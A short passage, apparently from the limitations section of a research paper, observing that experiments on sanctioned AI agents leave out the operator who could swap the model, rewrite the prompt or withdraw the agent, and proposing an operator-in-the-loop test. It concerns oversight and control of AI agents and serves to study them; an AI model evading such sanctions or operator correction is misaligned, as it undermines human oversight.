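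The operator is missing from these experiments as well. In all of them, a sanctioned agent keeps the same model and basic instructions. On a real platform, the operator can replace the model, rewrite the prompt or withdraw the agent. A more realistic test would let a person or a second program act as the operator, read each notice and change the agent before it returns. Repeat violations would then indicate whether the notice contained enough information to fix the fault.
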